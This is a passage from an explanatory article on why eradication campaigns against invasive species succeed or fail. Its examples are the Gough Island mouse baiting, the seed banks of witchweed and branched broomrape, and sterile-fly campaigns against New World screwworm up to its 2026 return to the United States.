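An independent panel of six specialists ranked the likely causes of the failure in a 2023 review, which RSPB's *Island Restoration News* (2024) summarises. The panel gave a high probability to two related causes, too little bait for so many large mice and competition for it from birds, slugs and other invertebrates. It gave a moderate to high probability to gaps in coverage and to alternative food. New Zealand's Island Eradication Advisory Group then reviewed the findings and found no definitive answer either. It did not accept that gaps on the ground alone had caused the failure.

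The rapid loss of bait, probably to slugs, is the best-tested part of the explanation. In the laboratory, groups of ten slugs ate about 40% of a wet pellet in five days. Dividing the daily loss in the field (0.26 grams per square metre) by what one slug ate in a day (0.02 grams) gives about 13 slugs per square metre, roughly the density the team saw while collecting them. Rain is a less likely cause, because pellets lasted about six times as long in the wetter highlands as in the lowlands, and the rapid loss after the third application came during dry weather.

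None of this proves that any mouse survived because slugs had eaten its bait. The measurements came from one corner of the island, mostly after mice there had become undetectable. Samaniego says the slugs' part in the failure may never be confirmed.

High winds may have blown pellets off course and left gaps in the bait. Pilots also sometimes returned with empty buckets, so part of a flight line may have received none. Bad weather delayed baiting in neighbouring blocks, so a mouse could move from an unbaited block into a baited one after the pellets there had gone. Crews spread more bait to deal with this, but nobody knows how well that worked.

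Researchers sampled more than 250 mice from the southern half of Gough after the operation, and genetic tests on some of them indicated that they descended from an extremely small number of survivors. This makes it less likely that mice survived in many places across the south. It fits a local gap in the bait or a small unusual group of mice better than a general shortage of bait. By April 2024, though, nobody had sampled mice from the rugged northern half.

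Some mice may have refused the bait, but this is still conjecture. After most of the mice died, the survivors had more natural food each, and the panel thought some might have ignored pellets when they found them. At a workshop in New Zealand in November 2023, specialists compared Gough with Midway Atoll in the North Pacific, where another mouse eradication had just failed. Springer, Wolfaardt and colleagues (2024), in *Factors Contributing to Recent House Mouse Eradication Failures on Islands*, report that the islands had little in common except that mice on both had learnt to eat seabirds. Mice accustomed to meat might be less interested in cereal pellets. But invertebrates also ate bait on both islands, so the comparison with Midway can't show whether mice survived because they refused the bait or because too little was left for them.

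The two mice in the cave were trying to get at the pellets, which is also evidence against the idea that survivors refused the bait. When someone asked whether offering unpoisoned bait first would have helped, the reply in Manaaki Whenua – Landcare Research's *Mice squeak through eradication attempt on Gough Island* was that the problem was availability, not palatability. Still, two mice are too few to rule out refusal among the other survivors.

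Resistance to the poison is also unproven. Laboratories tested 20 mice for brodifacoum and found it in all the larger ones, which researchers had presumed to be survivors. Two contained surprisingly high levels, so they may have been unusually tolerant or about to die. The residues do not prove that these mice ate pellets, because the mice may have eaten slugs, snails or earthworms on the island, which also contained the poison.

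Springer and colleagues note that both operations broadly followed best practice, and that the two failures could be coincidence after about 15 years in which nearly every mouse eradication succeeded. They also criticise managers for planning only for success. Teams often collect little information during an operation, so failures are hard to explain.

### Animals that avoid traps or bait

An eradication campaign can fail because a small group of animals avoids the method used, even if everything else goes well. Suppose an island has 1,000 possums, and 50 of them never enter traps. Each round of trapping catches 80% of the remaining possums that do enter traps, and the rounds are too close together for breeding to matter.

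| Round | Possums caught | Possums left | Left that avoid traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 760 | 240 | 50 |
| 2 | 152 | 88 | 50 |
| 3 | 30 | 58 | 50 |
| 4 | 6 | 52 | 50 |

By the fourth round the catch has fallen by more than 99%, but 52 possums remain and nearly all of them avoid traps. More traps would only reduce the population to the roughly 50 that avoid them sooner.

Animals can acquire this avoidance in two ways. Some learn it from a narrow escape, like the goats that learnt to avoid hunters, or from a dose of poison that makes them ill without killing them. Others inherit wariness or a tolerance for the poison. Inherited avoidance lasts longer because survivors pass it on, and their descendants make up most of the population that the next campaign has to remove. The RSPB says a second attempt on Gough might need stronger bait if the first has selected for tolerant mice.

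On Kapiti Island, managers used dogs as well as traps and poison. Dogs can find possums that neither step into traps nor eat poison. If a second method killed 90% of the 50 trap-avoiders in the example, five would remain, and a third, equally effective method would probably kill those.

The calculation assumes that an animal that escapes one method is no more likely than others to escape the next. But a possum wary of unfamiliar objects might avoid both traps and bait, leaving only the dogs to find it.

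Combining methods is harder on Gough, because nobody can hunt mice with dogs across 6,500 hectares of mountain and bog. But planners can vary the bait. In 2024 the RSPB planned to offer rats on Henderson and Pitcairn islands in the Pacific a choice of standard, protein-enriched and coconut-flavoured baits. Manufacturers can also make smaller pellets for mice, or use up to 50 parts per million of brodifacoum instead of the 20 used on Gough, though regulators may require new trials. Geneticists are studying whether releasing engineered mice after a poisoning campaign could stop the survivors from breeding. This relies on mating instead of feeding, so it might reach mice that refuse bait.

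### Dividing South Georgia into zones

On South Georgia, also in the South Atlantic, the rodent-infested land covered nearly fifteen times Gough's area, too much to clear in one season. But glaciers running down to the sea separated the stretches of ice-free coast where the rats lived, and few if any rats crossed them. The South Georgia Heritage Trust could therefore clear some zones in 2011 and the rest in 2013 and 2015 without rats moving back in. Later surveys found none, and the trust declared the island free of rodents in 2018.

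Bruce Robertson and Neil Gemmell had provided the reasoning in 2004, in a genetic study of South Georgia's rats. They proposed that managers identify "eradication units": populations that exchange so few members with their neighbours that managers can remove one without the others replacing it. To find them, geneticists compare DNA from animals in different places. The frequencies of genetic variants stay similar if two populations keep exchanging members, but otherwise drift apart by chance. Rats on opposite sides of a South Georgia glacier showed clear genetic differences.

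Similar DNA is harder to interpret than different DNA. Two populations may have similar DNA because animals move between them, or because the same ship brought the founders of both a few generations ago. The cautious choice is to treat them together.

Dividing an island into zones reduces how much must be treated again after a failure, though it doesn't make a perfect first attempt any more likely. If ten zones each have a 95% chance of success, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), but on average only half a zone needs treating again. On an undivided island with the same 60% chance, a failure anywhere means treating the whole island again. With zones, managers can also apply what they learn in the first zone to the rest.

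Crews on Gough also baited in blocks, but mice could cross the boundaries between them. The whole island was therefore one eradication unit, and the crews had to finish it in a single winter. This probably explains part of the difference in outcome between Gough and South Georgia. We can't tell how much from comparing them, because the main target on South Georgia was rats, not mice, and because slugs ate so much of the bait on Gough.

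### Survivors or newcomers

Managers who find a mouse on a cleared island need to know whether it survived the poison or arrived afterwards. If it survived, they must change how they bait, but if it came on a supply ship, the baiting may have been faultless and they need better quarantine. Spatz and colleagues could exclude reinvasions from their count of failures only where someone had established whether the mice were survivors or new arrivals.

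Broome and colleagues advise taking DNA samples before the operation from the island and from places that newcomers might come from. An animal found later should match one or the other, which would indicate whether it came from a surviving population or from elsewhere. On Gough, a single mouse 300 metres from the station could have been a stowaway, but mice in two other places made it much more likely that some had survived the operation. The brodifacoum in the larger mice also suggests this.

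DNA can also show how close an operation came to success. *Rat eradication comes within a whisker!* describes a failed attempt on Henderson Island. Researchers compared rats from before and after the bait drop at 18 places in the genome, along with samples from around the Pacific, and ruled out reintroduction. They then estimated the number of survivors from how far the frequencies of genetic variants had shifted. If only N animals breed, a variant with frequency p typically shifts in the next generation by about

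√(p(1 − p) / 2N).

If half the chromosomes carry a variant, its frequency typically shifts by chance by about 5 percentage points when 50 animals breed and 16 when five do. The shifts on Henderson suggested that there were about 50 breeding rats, or 60 to 80 rats in all. The rats showed no sign of resistance to brodifacoum, so the same poison could still work.

Repeat attempts often succeed. *Factors leading to successful island rodent eradications following initial failure (2021)* examined 17 islands where a first attempt had failed. Managers eradicated the rodents on 14 of them, 12 at the second attempt and two at the third. The review found operational faults in every failed attempt, such as poor planning, low-quality bait or gaps in coverage, though it could not always show that these had caused the failure. If the usual cause were inherited refusal of the bait or resistance to the poison,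 second attempts would probably have failed more often.

Island projects have continued since Gough and Midway. Island Conservation (2026), which runs such campaigns, lists successes on Nukufetau Atoll, Tepuka and Falefatu in Tuvalu, which it announced in July 2025. The RSPB intends to try again on Gough. Although the first operation there failed, it helped the birds for a time. About 75% of Tristan albatross nests succeeded in the first full season afterwards, compared with an average of 30% over the previous 20 years. But in the 2022–23 season a camera filmed a mouse attacking a prion chick, which later died.

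## Witchweed and branched broomrape: seeds that outlast the campaign

Mice that survive a poison drop soon reveal themselves by breeding, but a plant's seeds can survive in the soil for decades. A crew that kills every visible plant in a field leaves this stock of live seeds, called the seed bank, untouched. Putting every individual at risk therefore means reaching seeds that nobody can see and ordinary weedkillers don't kill.

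Governments have spent decades trying to eradicate two weeds of this kind, witchweed in the United States and branched broomrape in Australia. Both are parasites that feed through the roots of other plants. Witchweed attacks grasses, including maize and sorghum, while branched broomrape attacks broad-leaved plants and can make vegetables such as carrots unsaleable. Their seeds are as fine as dust and germinate only when a chemical from a host's root reaches them.

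### How long a seed bank lasts

Suppose a field contains a million live seeds, no plant adds to them, and a fraction s survives each year. The expected number left after t years is

1,000,000 × s^t,

which falls below one after ln(1,000,000) / ln(1/s) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Seeds surviving each year | Years until fewer than one is expected | Years until there is a 95% chance that none is left |
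|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12 | 14 |
| 50% | 20 | 24 |
| 80% | 62 | 75 |
| 90% | 131 | 160 |

The times in the last column are longer because, when the expected number of remaining seeds is one, the chance that none remain is only about 37%.

The survival rate matters far more than the size of the seed bank. Ten times as many seeds would add about three years at 50% annual survival and ten years at 80%. Real seeds may not die at a steady rate, so the table is only a rough guide.

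It also assumes that no plant ever sets seed. A single witchweed plant can produce up to 50,000 seeds, according to the Weed Science Society of America's *50-Year War Against Witchweed May Be Nearing Its Final Skirmish* (2010). At 50% survival, 15 years without new seed would reduce the million seeds to about 31. If crews then missed one plant and it shed 50,000 seeds, the field would have as many seeds as it did a little over four years into the campaign. Clearing them would take another 16 years without new seed, so the whole campaign would last 31 years instead of 20.

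Crews therefore have to find nearly every plant. Suppose that half the seeds survive each year and that one seed in a hundred grows into a flowering plant. If crews miss a fraction m of those plants, and each missed plant sheds 50,000 seeds, the seed bank multiplies each year by

0.5 + 0.01 × m × 50,000.

This exceeds one when m exceeds 0.001, so the seed bank grows if crews miss more than one plant in a thousand. Most plants probably produce fewer seeds than the maximum, and many seeds land where they can't grow. But even with a tenth as many seeds, the seed bank would grow if crews missed more than one plant in a hundred.

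### Witchweed in the Carolinas

*Overview and status of the witchweed (striga asiatica) eradication program* (2011) dates the first detection of witchweed in the Western Hemisphere to July 1956, in a corn field in Columbus County, North Carolina. Congress began paying for eradication the next year and still does. The US Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) works with North and South Carolina on the campaign. APHIS says the work consists of surveys to find and map every infestation, quarantines to stop people from spreading the seed, and treatment to stop plants from producing more.

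The quarantine covers individual sites. APHIS restricts what people may move from these sites to other states and lifts the restrictions once the land is clear of witchweed, as it did for one South Carolina farm in *Witchweed Quarantine Regulations; Regulated Areas in North Carolina and South Carolina* (2007). Federal rules let APHIS regulate less than a whole state only if the state enforces an equivalent quarantine within its borders (APHIS, 2024), as both Carolinas do.

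By the end of September 2025, the campaign had reduced the regulated area from 440,226 acres (about 178,000 hectares) to 2,530 acres (about 1,020 hectares), a fall of 99.4%, according to APHIS's *PPQ 2025 Annual Report*. The remaining land is in seven counties, which no longer include Columbus County.

Witchweed is growing on only part of that land. APHIS's *2024 Witchweed Regulated Area* (2024) lists 1,182 acres as infested and 1,349 as released, meaning that crews still survey them to confirm that the seed bank has run out. APHIS's map for the previous year, *2023 Witchweed Regulated Areas* (2023), listed 1,345 infested acres and 1,975 released ones. Some of the decrease may come from better measurement, because in July 2024 APHIS began defining the regulated land by field instead of by farm.

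The last 1% of the infested land has still not been cleared after more than twenty years. APHIS (2003) reported in a factsheet headed "Eradication Within Reach" that 99% of the infested land was clear and 400 infested acres remained in South Carolina. In 2010 the national programme manager, Alan Tasker, again put progress at 99%. South Carolina still had 212 infested acres in 2024, about half the 2003 figure.

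In the 2025 fiscal year, crews surveyed more than 20,000 acres for witchweed, about eight times the regulated area, and found four newly infested or reinfested acres. APHIS says the seeds can survive for up to 15 years. A million seeds would fall below one in that time only if no more than about 40% survived each year. Because the seeds need a host to germinate, a field planted with non-host crops may show no witchweed for years and then produce some when a farmer grows maize again.

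### Making seeds germinate without a host

The need for a host also makes these weeds vulnerable. Their dust-sized seeds contain very little food, so a seedling dies unless it soon reaches a host root. If a chemical makes the seed germinate when no host is growing nearby, the seedling starves, which weed scientists call suicidal germination. In the Carolinas, crews have injected infested soil with ethylene gas, which makes witchweed seeds germinate much as a host root would. The crews do not have to find the seeds as long as the gas reaches them.

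Some crops, known as false hosts, work in a similar way. Their roots trigger germination, but the parasite cannot live on them. Australia has used false hosts and fumigation against its own outbreak of the same species, as Plant Health Australia's *Eradication of red witchweed on track* describes. Reviewers in 2019 judged eradication there technically feasible but the planned timetable too short.

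Forced germination can shorten an eradication campaign by decades. If 80% of the seeds in a seed bank survive each year, a million seeds take about 62 years to fall below one. Adding a yearly treatment that removes three-quarters of the remaining seeds lowers yearly survival to 20% and shortens that time to about nine years.

This works only if the treatment eventually reaches every seed. Broomrape seeds respond to a trigger only after staying moist for a while within a certain temperature range. A seed that is too dry one year may respond the next, so repeating the treatment helps. But a seed buried deeper than the chemical penetrates will survive every round, like the possums that never enter traps.

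### Branched broomrape in South Australia

The first known infestation of branched broomrape on South Australian farmland was in 1992, on a farm near Bowhill in the dry Murray Mallee region. The state government fumigated it and several small outbreaks that followed. The figures below come from *Broomrape History* by Philip Warren, who managed the eradication programme. The state's primary industries department, PIRSA, published it.

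| Survey | Infested properties | Infestations | Area (ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–99 | 10 | 16 | 160 |
| Spring 1999 | 55 | 116 | 1,300 |
| Spring 2000 | 130 | 236 | about 11,000 |
| 2010 | 294 | 824 | 58,381 |

The areas for 2000 and 2010 count whole paddocks, of which the plants occupied about 7,535 hectares in 2010. Much of the early increase probably came from finding existing infestations rather than from spread, because systematic surveys began only in 1999 and grazing and herbicides had been hiding the weed. The managers therefore took on a national eradication programme in 2001 without knowing how large the infestation was.

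Broomrape spends most of its life underground. A pale flowering shoot comes up in spring and sets seed within a few days, so spraying visible shoots is futile. Farmers had to kill the host plants earlier, after the parasite had attached to their roots but before it flowered. Researchers built a model that used autumn rainfall and daily temperatures to predict this short period, and the programme hired aircraft to spray large areas in time.

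Each spring about 17 teams of two searched for flowering plants. They surveyed around 350,000 hectares a year, including every paddock in the quarantine area. They wore rubber boots and plasticised overalls in the heat. Whoever found the most infestations won a "broomraper of the year" award. The programme also trained a Labrador called Fudge to smell the plants, but she indicated only some of them, and the programme retired her.

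Killing the hosts made the surveys less informative, because broomrape doesn't come up without a host even if the soil is full of seed. The programme planned to release a paddock from quarantine after 12 years of surveys that found no broomrape. But 12 years of thorough weed control could produce the same record whether the seeds were dead or dormant. Researchers developed a DNA test that estimated the number of seeds in a soil sample, so they could detect seeds without waiting for a host to grow.

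The waiting period also proved too short. A million seeds would fall below one in 12 years only if fewer than about 32% survived each year. In a field trial that began in 2003, nearly all the seeds in a loamy soil were still alive four years later. On a sandy rise, numbers fell moderately for three years and then appeared to increase, presumably because of a sampling error, since there were no hosts. According to PIRSA's history, the results would extend the programme to 2035.

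Fumigation could kill the seeds, but not cheaply. Treating 40 hectares with methyl bromide, a gas that damages the ozone layer, cost around A$0.7 million, or A$17,500 a hectare. At that price, treating all 7,535 hectares would have cost about A$130 million, roughly three times what the programme spent in total. Two other treatments were cheaper but left more seeds alive:

- **Basamid**, a granular fumigant, killed seeds at high concentrations and triggered suicidal germination at low ones. It reduced the seed bank by up to 75%.
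- **Pine oil** dissolved fats in the seeds. It reduced the seed bank by only 30%, and 20,000 litres a hectare wetted just the top 10 to 15 millimetres of soil.

Ignoring natural decay, we would need about ten Basamid treatments, each working at its best, or 39 pine oil treatments to kill a million seeds. In 2008 the programme treated 330 hectares with one or the other for A$1.19 million. At the same cost per hectare, treating the whole infested area once would have cost about A$27 million, more than six times the programme's yearly budget of A$4.2 million. Managers used the two treatments mainly on small areas and relied on farmers to prevent new seed while the old seed died.

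### Why South Australia stopped

A national review concluded in 2011 that eradication was no longer technically feasible within the programme's budget. According to PIRSA, this was because surveyors were still finding infestations outside the quarantine area, which had grown to almost 210,000 hectares, and because the research showed that seeds would survive for decades. Another reason was that flowering plants had come up in 11.5% of the known infested paddocks, above the target of 8%. The seed bank might have grown instead of shrinking in those paddocks, which numbered about 95.

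Panetta's model in *Estimating and influencing the duration of weed eradication programmes* (2011) shows why those paddocks matter. It treats an infestation as active until surveyors have found no plants for at least 12 months. The infestation then moves into monitoring, but returns to active if a plant appears. The length of the campaign depends on how quickly infestations move in each direction, so a programme can clear paddocks every year and get no closer to finishing.

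The remaining reason was that the plant was probably less dangerous than everyone had thought. In March 2011, geneticists in Europe identified it as a related species that mostly lives on plants in the daisy family and does less damage to crops.

The original economic case looks weak. Consultants had estimated future losses at A$243 million, partly by assuming that the weed would spread across most of Australia's farmland and substantially reduce yields, but staff never saw significant crop losses during the programme. The other main fear was trouble in domestic or export markets. The authorities lifted the last quarantine restrictions by 2014, and by 2022 there was no evidence of such trouble.

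A defender of the programme could reply that managers had to act on the identification they had, and that heavy herbicide use may have prevented some of the losses. These are stronger reasons for starting the programme than for continuing it so long. Reviews in 2003, 2004, 2005 and 2008 all found eradication feasible, although the seed trial was giving cause for concern by 2008.

Warren concludes that by the time authorities notice a weed like this and react, eradicating it is difficult or impossible. He doesn't blame a shortage of money or support. The programme spent about A$42 million, and most landholders cooperated.

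### Infested area and the chance of success

The weed scientists Dane Panetta and Susan Timmins proposed a way to compare weeds before a campaign begins. EPPO's *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions* (2007), a summary by the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization, gives their formula for the effort required:

effort = A × (L + D + B + C).

A is the gross infested area, meaning all the land over which the weed is scattered and which crews must search. The other letters are scores for four kinds of obstacle:

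- **Logistics (L):** how many separate infestations there are, and how hard they are to get to.
- **Detection (D):** how long the plant is visible each year, and whether searchers can spot it before it reproduces.
- **Biology (B):** how soon it reproduces, how long its seeds live, and whether it can regrow from fragments.
- **Control (C):** how many treatments it takes to kill the largest plants, and how the weed spreads.

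Broomrape would score badly on nearly all of these. It grew on 294 properties, appeared only when it was about to set seed, had seeds that lived for decades, and could travel on farm machinery. The formula is better for ranking weeds than for deciding whether eradication is possible, because it adds the scores together. Easy access can offset very long-lived seeds in the total, even though it doesn't shorten the wait for those seeds to die.

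The formula multiplies everything else by area, and results from California suggest that area deserves this weight. In Veitch and Clout's *Turning the tide* (2002), Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn examined 53 infestations of 18 weed species that the state's agriculture department had tried to eradicate since 1972. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

| Gross area (ha) | Eradicated | Still under way | Share eradicated | Average work hours, eradicated | Average work hours, still under way |
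|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 13 | 2 | 87% | 63 | 174 |
| 0.1–1 | 3 | 4 | 43% | 180 | 277 |
| 1.1–100 | 5 | 9 | 36% | 1,496 | 1,577 |
| 101–1,000 | 3 | 10 | 23% | 1,845 | 17,194 |
| Over 1,000 | 0 | 4 | 0% | – | 42,751 |

Some of the unfinished campaigns may have succeeded later, so the shares are not final success rates. At Rejmánek and Pitcairn's rate of US$96 an hour, the four largest campaigns had already cost an average of about US$4.1 million each. Effort per hectare fell as the area grew, so total effort rose more slowly than the formula's simple multiplication implies. But Rejmánek and Pitcairn suspect that the largest infestations remained partly because they received too little effort per hectare.

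In each of the three successes above 100 hectares, crews had a large area to search, but the plants they treated covered less than one hectare. Nobody in this sample eradicated a weed that densely covered hundreds of hectares.

California also counted a weed as eradicated after three years without a plant. That test is weak for any species whose seeds live much longer. A witchweed field could pass it while still holding live seeds, because three years is less than half the time they can survive.

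Small infestations aren't always eradicated either. *Progress toward Environmental Weed Eradication in New Zealand* (Howell, 2012) reviewed 111 programmes run by the country's conservation department. Only four had removed every known plant, each from a total area of less than one hectare, and many programmes of similar size had not succeeded. The department had abandoned 21 programmes, and misjudging the extent of the infestation appeared to be a major problem in these.

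The largest successful eradication Panetta could find in the records covered 2,480 hectares in Western Australia. He considers it highly atypical because people had introduced the plant, *Bassia scoparia*, on purpose and managers did not need to search for the edges of the infestation. Broomrape occupied about three times that area, scattered over a quarantine zone more than eighty times the size of the *Bassia* infestation.

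Witchweed initially infested a far larger area than broomrape, but that area has since shrunk by more than 99%. The campaign against witchweed has probably gone better because witchweed seeds die sooner and can be forced to germinate, and because the federal government has funded the work for nearly seventy years. By about 2001 the campaign had cost more than US$250 million, and Rejmánek and Pitcairn classed it as a successful containment, not an eradication.

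## The New World screwworm: keeping a cleared region clear

The New World screwworm is a fly whose maggots eat living flesh. Between the 1950s and the end of the 1990s, governments cleared it from the United States, Mexico and Central America. Unlike broomrape, it leaves nothing in the soil that lasts for decades, so a cleared region stays clear until flies or infested animals come in from elsewhere. But the fly still lives in South America, which is connected to Panama by land, so the programme had to defend that border permanently. That defence failed in 2022–23, and by November 2026 the fly was back in three American states.

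A female screwworm lays up to 450 eggs at a time on the edge of a wound, which may be no bigger than a tick bite. The eggs hatch within a day. The maggots burrow into the flesh and widen the wound, which attracts more flies. They then drop to the ground to pupate. The life cycle can take as little as 20 days. Repeated infestation can kill a full-grown cow. Mastrangelo and Welch (2012), in *An Overview of the Components of AW-IPM Campaigns*, cite 230,000 cases in the United States in 1935, and losses of about $20 million a year in the south-east and $50–100 million in the south-west.

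Ranchers can treat wounds with insecticide, but sprays and ointments usually protect an animal for a week at most, so they would have to inspect every animal at least twice a week. That is impractical on a large ranch, and deer would still go untreated. Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), wanted to stop the flies from breeding. In the 1930s he noticed that males mate with many females but a female usually mates only once. He also noticed that the flies were sparse. The USDA's *The Life and Vision of Edward F. Knipling* puts their winter density at perhaps 25 to 50 per square mile, few enough that factory-reared flies could outnumber them.

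The sterile insect technique, which grew out of this idea, works as follows:

1. Factory workers rear the maggots on an artificial diet, originally ground meat.
2. They expose the pupae to gamma rays. The radiation breaks the chromosomes in the sperm, and the pieces rejoin wrongly, so any embryo that the sperm fertilises soon dies.
3. Aircraft scatter the sterile flies over the whole infested area. Both sexes go out together, but the males do the work.
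4. The sterile males compete with wild males for wild females. A female that mates with a sterile male lays eggs that don't hatch, and because she doesn't mate again, she leaves no young.
5. The programme repeats the releases over several generations, because new wild females keep emerging and the sterile males soon die.

In an early cage experiment that Van der Vloedt and Klassen describe in *The development and application of the sterile insect technique (SIT)*, sterile males outnumbered fertile ones nine to one, and 10% of the females laid fertile eggs, as we would expect if females choose mates at random.

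### Knipling's table

Knipling (1955) explained the principle in *Possibilities of Insect Control or Eradication*. His standard example starts with one million wild females, an equal number of wild males, and a release of two million sterile males in every generation. If N is the number of wild females and S the number of sterile males, the number of females that mate with a wild male is

N × N / (N + S).

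Suppose that each of these females leaves one daughter that survives to breed. The population then shrinks like this:

| Generation | Wild females | Sterile males per wild male | Share of matings that are sterile | Wild females in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 66.7% | 333,333 |
| 2 | 333,333 | 6 | 85.7% | 47,619 |
| 3 | 47,619 | 42 | 97.7% | 1,107 |
| 4 | 1,107 | 1,806 | 99.9% | fewer than one |

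The number of sterile males released stays the same, but each generation has fewer wild males to compete with them. The releases therefore become more effective as the population shrinks, whereas goat hunters remove a smaller share of the herd as it shrinks. Nobody has to find the last screwworms, because the sterile males seek out the females.

### What the table leaves out

A population that can only replace itself is unusually easy to eradicate. If each fertile female leaves L daughters that survive to breed, the next generation numbers L × N × N / (N + S), which is smaller than N only if

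**N < S / (L − 1).**

*Deconstructing the eradication of new world screwworm in North America*, by Gutierrez, Ponti and Arias (2019), gives a potential doubling time of 14 days, or nearly threefold growth over a 20-day generation. With L = 3 and two million sterile males, the tipping point is exactly one million wild females, so Knipling's population would stay the same size. A population of 900,000 would die out in nine generations, while one of 1.1 million would keep growing despite the releases.

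So the method works well only against a small population. Against a large one, the programme must release more sterile flies, wait for bad weather to reduce the wild population, or first kill some of the wild flies by other means. In the tropics the fly usually breeds far more slowly than it could, with field populations taking 54 to 139 days to double. With a doubling time of 54 days, L is only about 1.3, and the same two million sterile males could reduce a population of nearly seven million females.

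The table also assumes that sterile males compete as well as wild ones and that aircraft release them where the females are. Real releases fell far short of this. Gutierrez and colleagues compared the number of flies their model needed with the number programmes released and, by their own rough estimate, releases were about 1.7% effective. If that is right, Knipling's two million males would have to be about 118 million. Factory strains also change in captivity, and Van der Vloedt and Klassen say the programme must replace them about every 18 months.

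Females might also evolve to avoid sterile males, much as trap-shy possums pass on their wariness. *The sterile insect technique is protected from evolution of mate discrimination* models this and finds that a steady release usually makes the population collapse before such females become common. Sterile males soon so outnumber wild ones that even a choosy female struggles to find a fertile mate.

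Finally, mated females must not fly in from outside. A female that has mated with a wild male can lay fertile eggs however many sterile males surround her. On Sanibel Island, five kilometres off Florida, field workers released 38 sterile males per square kilometre each week. About 80% of the egg masses became sterile, but the flies persisted, probably because mated females kept arriving from the mainland. Curaçao was a better test because it is 64 kilometres off Venezuela. Releasing 78 sterile flies per square kilometre each week had little effect there, but releasing about 150 eradicated the fly in seven weeks.

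### From Florida to Panama

After Curaçao, ranchers in Florida persuaded the state and Congress to pay for a campaign, which began in 1957. According to Esteva and Yang, 20 aircraft released two billion sterile flies over 85,000 square miles in 18 months, at a cost of about $10 million. The factory that reared the flies used 40 tons of ground meat a week. USDA also set up 13 inspection stations along the Mississippi and Pearl rivers, where inspectors sprayed all livestock entering the area and treated their wounds.

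The south-west was harder because it had no barrier against Mexico. Releases began in Texas in 1962, and officials considered the fly eradicated from the United States in 1966. Two years later, Science News reported an "alarming increase". Monsoon winds carried flies north from Mexico, and in a mild winter they survived and bred in south Texas. In late 1971 aircraft released an average of 135 million sterile flies a week, at 1,140 to 1,520 per square kilometre, but there were still 95,600 cases the next year. The last locally acquired case was in 1982.

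One critic, Readshaw, argued that cold weather had suppressed the fly and that eradication was a "grand delusion". The yearly figures partly support him. Gutierrez and colleagues found that the previous year's cold and rainfall predicted the number of cases, while the number of sterile flies released had no significant effect. The winters of 1976 to 1980 were also cold. But the model built by Gutierrez and colleagues predicted large outbreaks in 2007, 2009 and 2010, when the weather suited the fly again, and none came. Cold alone would not have kept the fly away for decades. It probably pushed the population below the tipping point, and the releases could then eliminate it.

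Texas would never be secure while Mexico had the fly, so the programme moved south, through Mexico in the 1980s and on to southern Panama by the late 1990s. The effort cost more than $750 million. Each advance protected more land and, because the continent narrows to the south, left a shorter border to defend. The programme stopped advancing at the Darién, the forested neck of land between Panama and Colombia, and began a permanent defence there.

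Van der Vloedt and Klassen write that such a barrier needs sterile flies across a zone wider than the insect can fly, and checkpoints to stop people from carrying it across in their animals. A female that has already mated can still lay fertile eggs, but if the zone is wide enough, she will lay them inside it, where her daughters will emerge among sterile males and probably mate with them. Females travel only about three kilometres in warm, humid country with plenty of animals, which favours a barrier in Panama. In dry country, they have travelled 300 kilometres with the wind behind them.

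However wide the barrier zone is, a truck can carry an infested cow across it in a day. A single cow can carry hundreds of maggots, which will emerge as adult flies wherever she is taken. A cattle trader can therefore undo an eradication, just as people did when they returned goats to the Galápagos islands.

### Removing the fly when it came back

The fly has returned to several cleared places and, in most cases, been eradicated again. On Curaçao it reappeared in December 1975, probably in livestock from Venezuela or Colombia, and was firmly re-established six months later. In 1977 a team dropped small cardboard tubes containing an attractant and poison, which reduced the adult flies by an estimated 65–85% in 15 weeks. The team then released 1,575 sterile flies per square kilometre each week, which eliminated the rest in three or four weeks. The two methods work well together because poison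 bait is effective when flies are abundant, and sterile males work best when they are scarce.

In 1988 the fly reached Libya, across an ocean from its native range. By 1990 it had infested 20,000 square kilometres, and monthly cases rose that year from 95 in January to 2,915 in October. Planners feared there might be 20 million fertile flies by midsummer 1991. They wanted at least ten sterile flies for each wild one, or at least 200 million, but the factory in Mexico could supply only 40 to 100 million a week.

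They therefore aimed to have the campaign running well by February 1991, when cold would have shrunk the wild population and the same supply of sterile flies would outnumber it most heavily. Otherwise they would probably have to wait for the next winter, and the fly might meanwhile spread to parts of Africa too warm for winter to reduce its numbers. They met the deadline, and the outbreak ended in 1991.

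Sterile flies also ended an outbreak in the Florida Keys. The fly appeared there in 2016, mainly among the islands' small, endangered deer, and was gone by 2017. On Curaçao and in the Keys, the sea slowed the fly's spread while the authorities organised a response. In Libya, desert surrounded much of the infested area, and a factory on another continent was already rearing sterile flies.

### The barrier fails

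Panama declared an animal-health emergency in July 2023, after cases in livestock surged. According to *Of cattle and humans*, the outbreak spread to Costa Rica, Nicaragua, Honduras and Guatemala over the following year. It reached Mexico in 2024. By September 2025 Mexico had more than 500 active cases in cattle, The Independent reported in *Mexico activates emergency controls after flesh-eating worm found near US border*. *Human Myiasis Resulting from Reemergence of Cochliomyia hominivorax Screwworm, Mexico, 2025–2026* reports 204 human cases in Mexico between April 2025 and March 2026. Six patients died, though doctors had attributed only one death directly to the fly.

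Nobody has established exactly how the fly got past the barrier. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization lists increased animal movement, illegal livestock trade, environmental pressures, and gaps in surveillance and response as factors. The case for cattle movement is strong, at least for the later spread. In September 2025 an infested cow was found in Sabinas Hidalgo, less than 70 miles from Texas. Texas Public Radio's *Mexico reports its northernmost detection of New World screwworm* (2025) puts the previous northernmost case about 370 miles further south. According to early reports, the cow had arrived at a feedlot there from an infested part of southern Mexico. A fly that normally travels a few kilometres would have needed many generations to cover that distance.

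The first American case followed on 3 June 2026, when officials found maggots around the navel of a three-week-old calf in Zavala County, Texas, according to USDA APHIS's *USDA Confirms Presence of New World Screwworm in the United States*. By 29 November, USDA had confirmed 191 infested animals in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, according to KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026). The June and July figure below is that total minus the cases from the other months.

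| Period in 2026 | Confirmed animal cases in the United States |
|---|---|
| June and July | 44 |
| August | 4 |
| September | 3 |
| October | 36 |
| 1–29 November | 104 |

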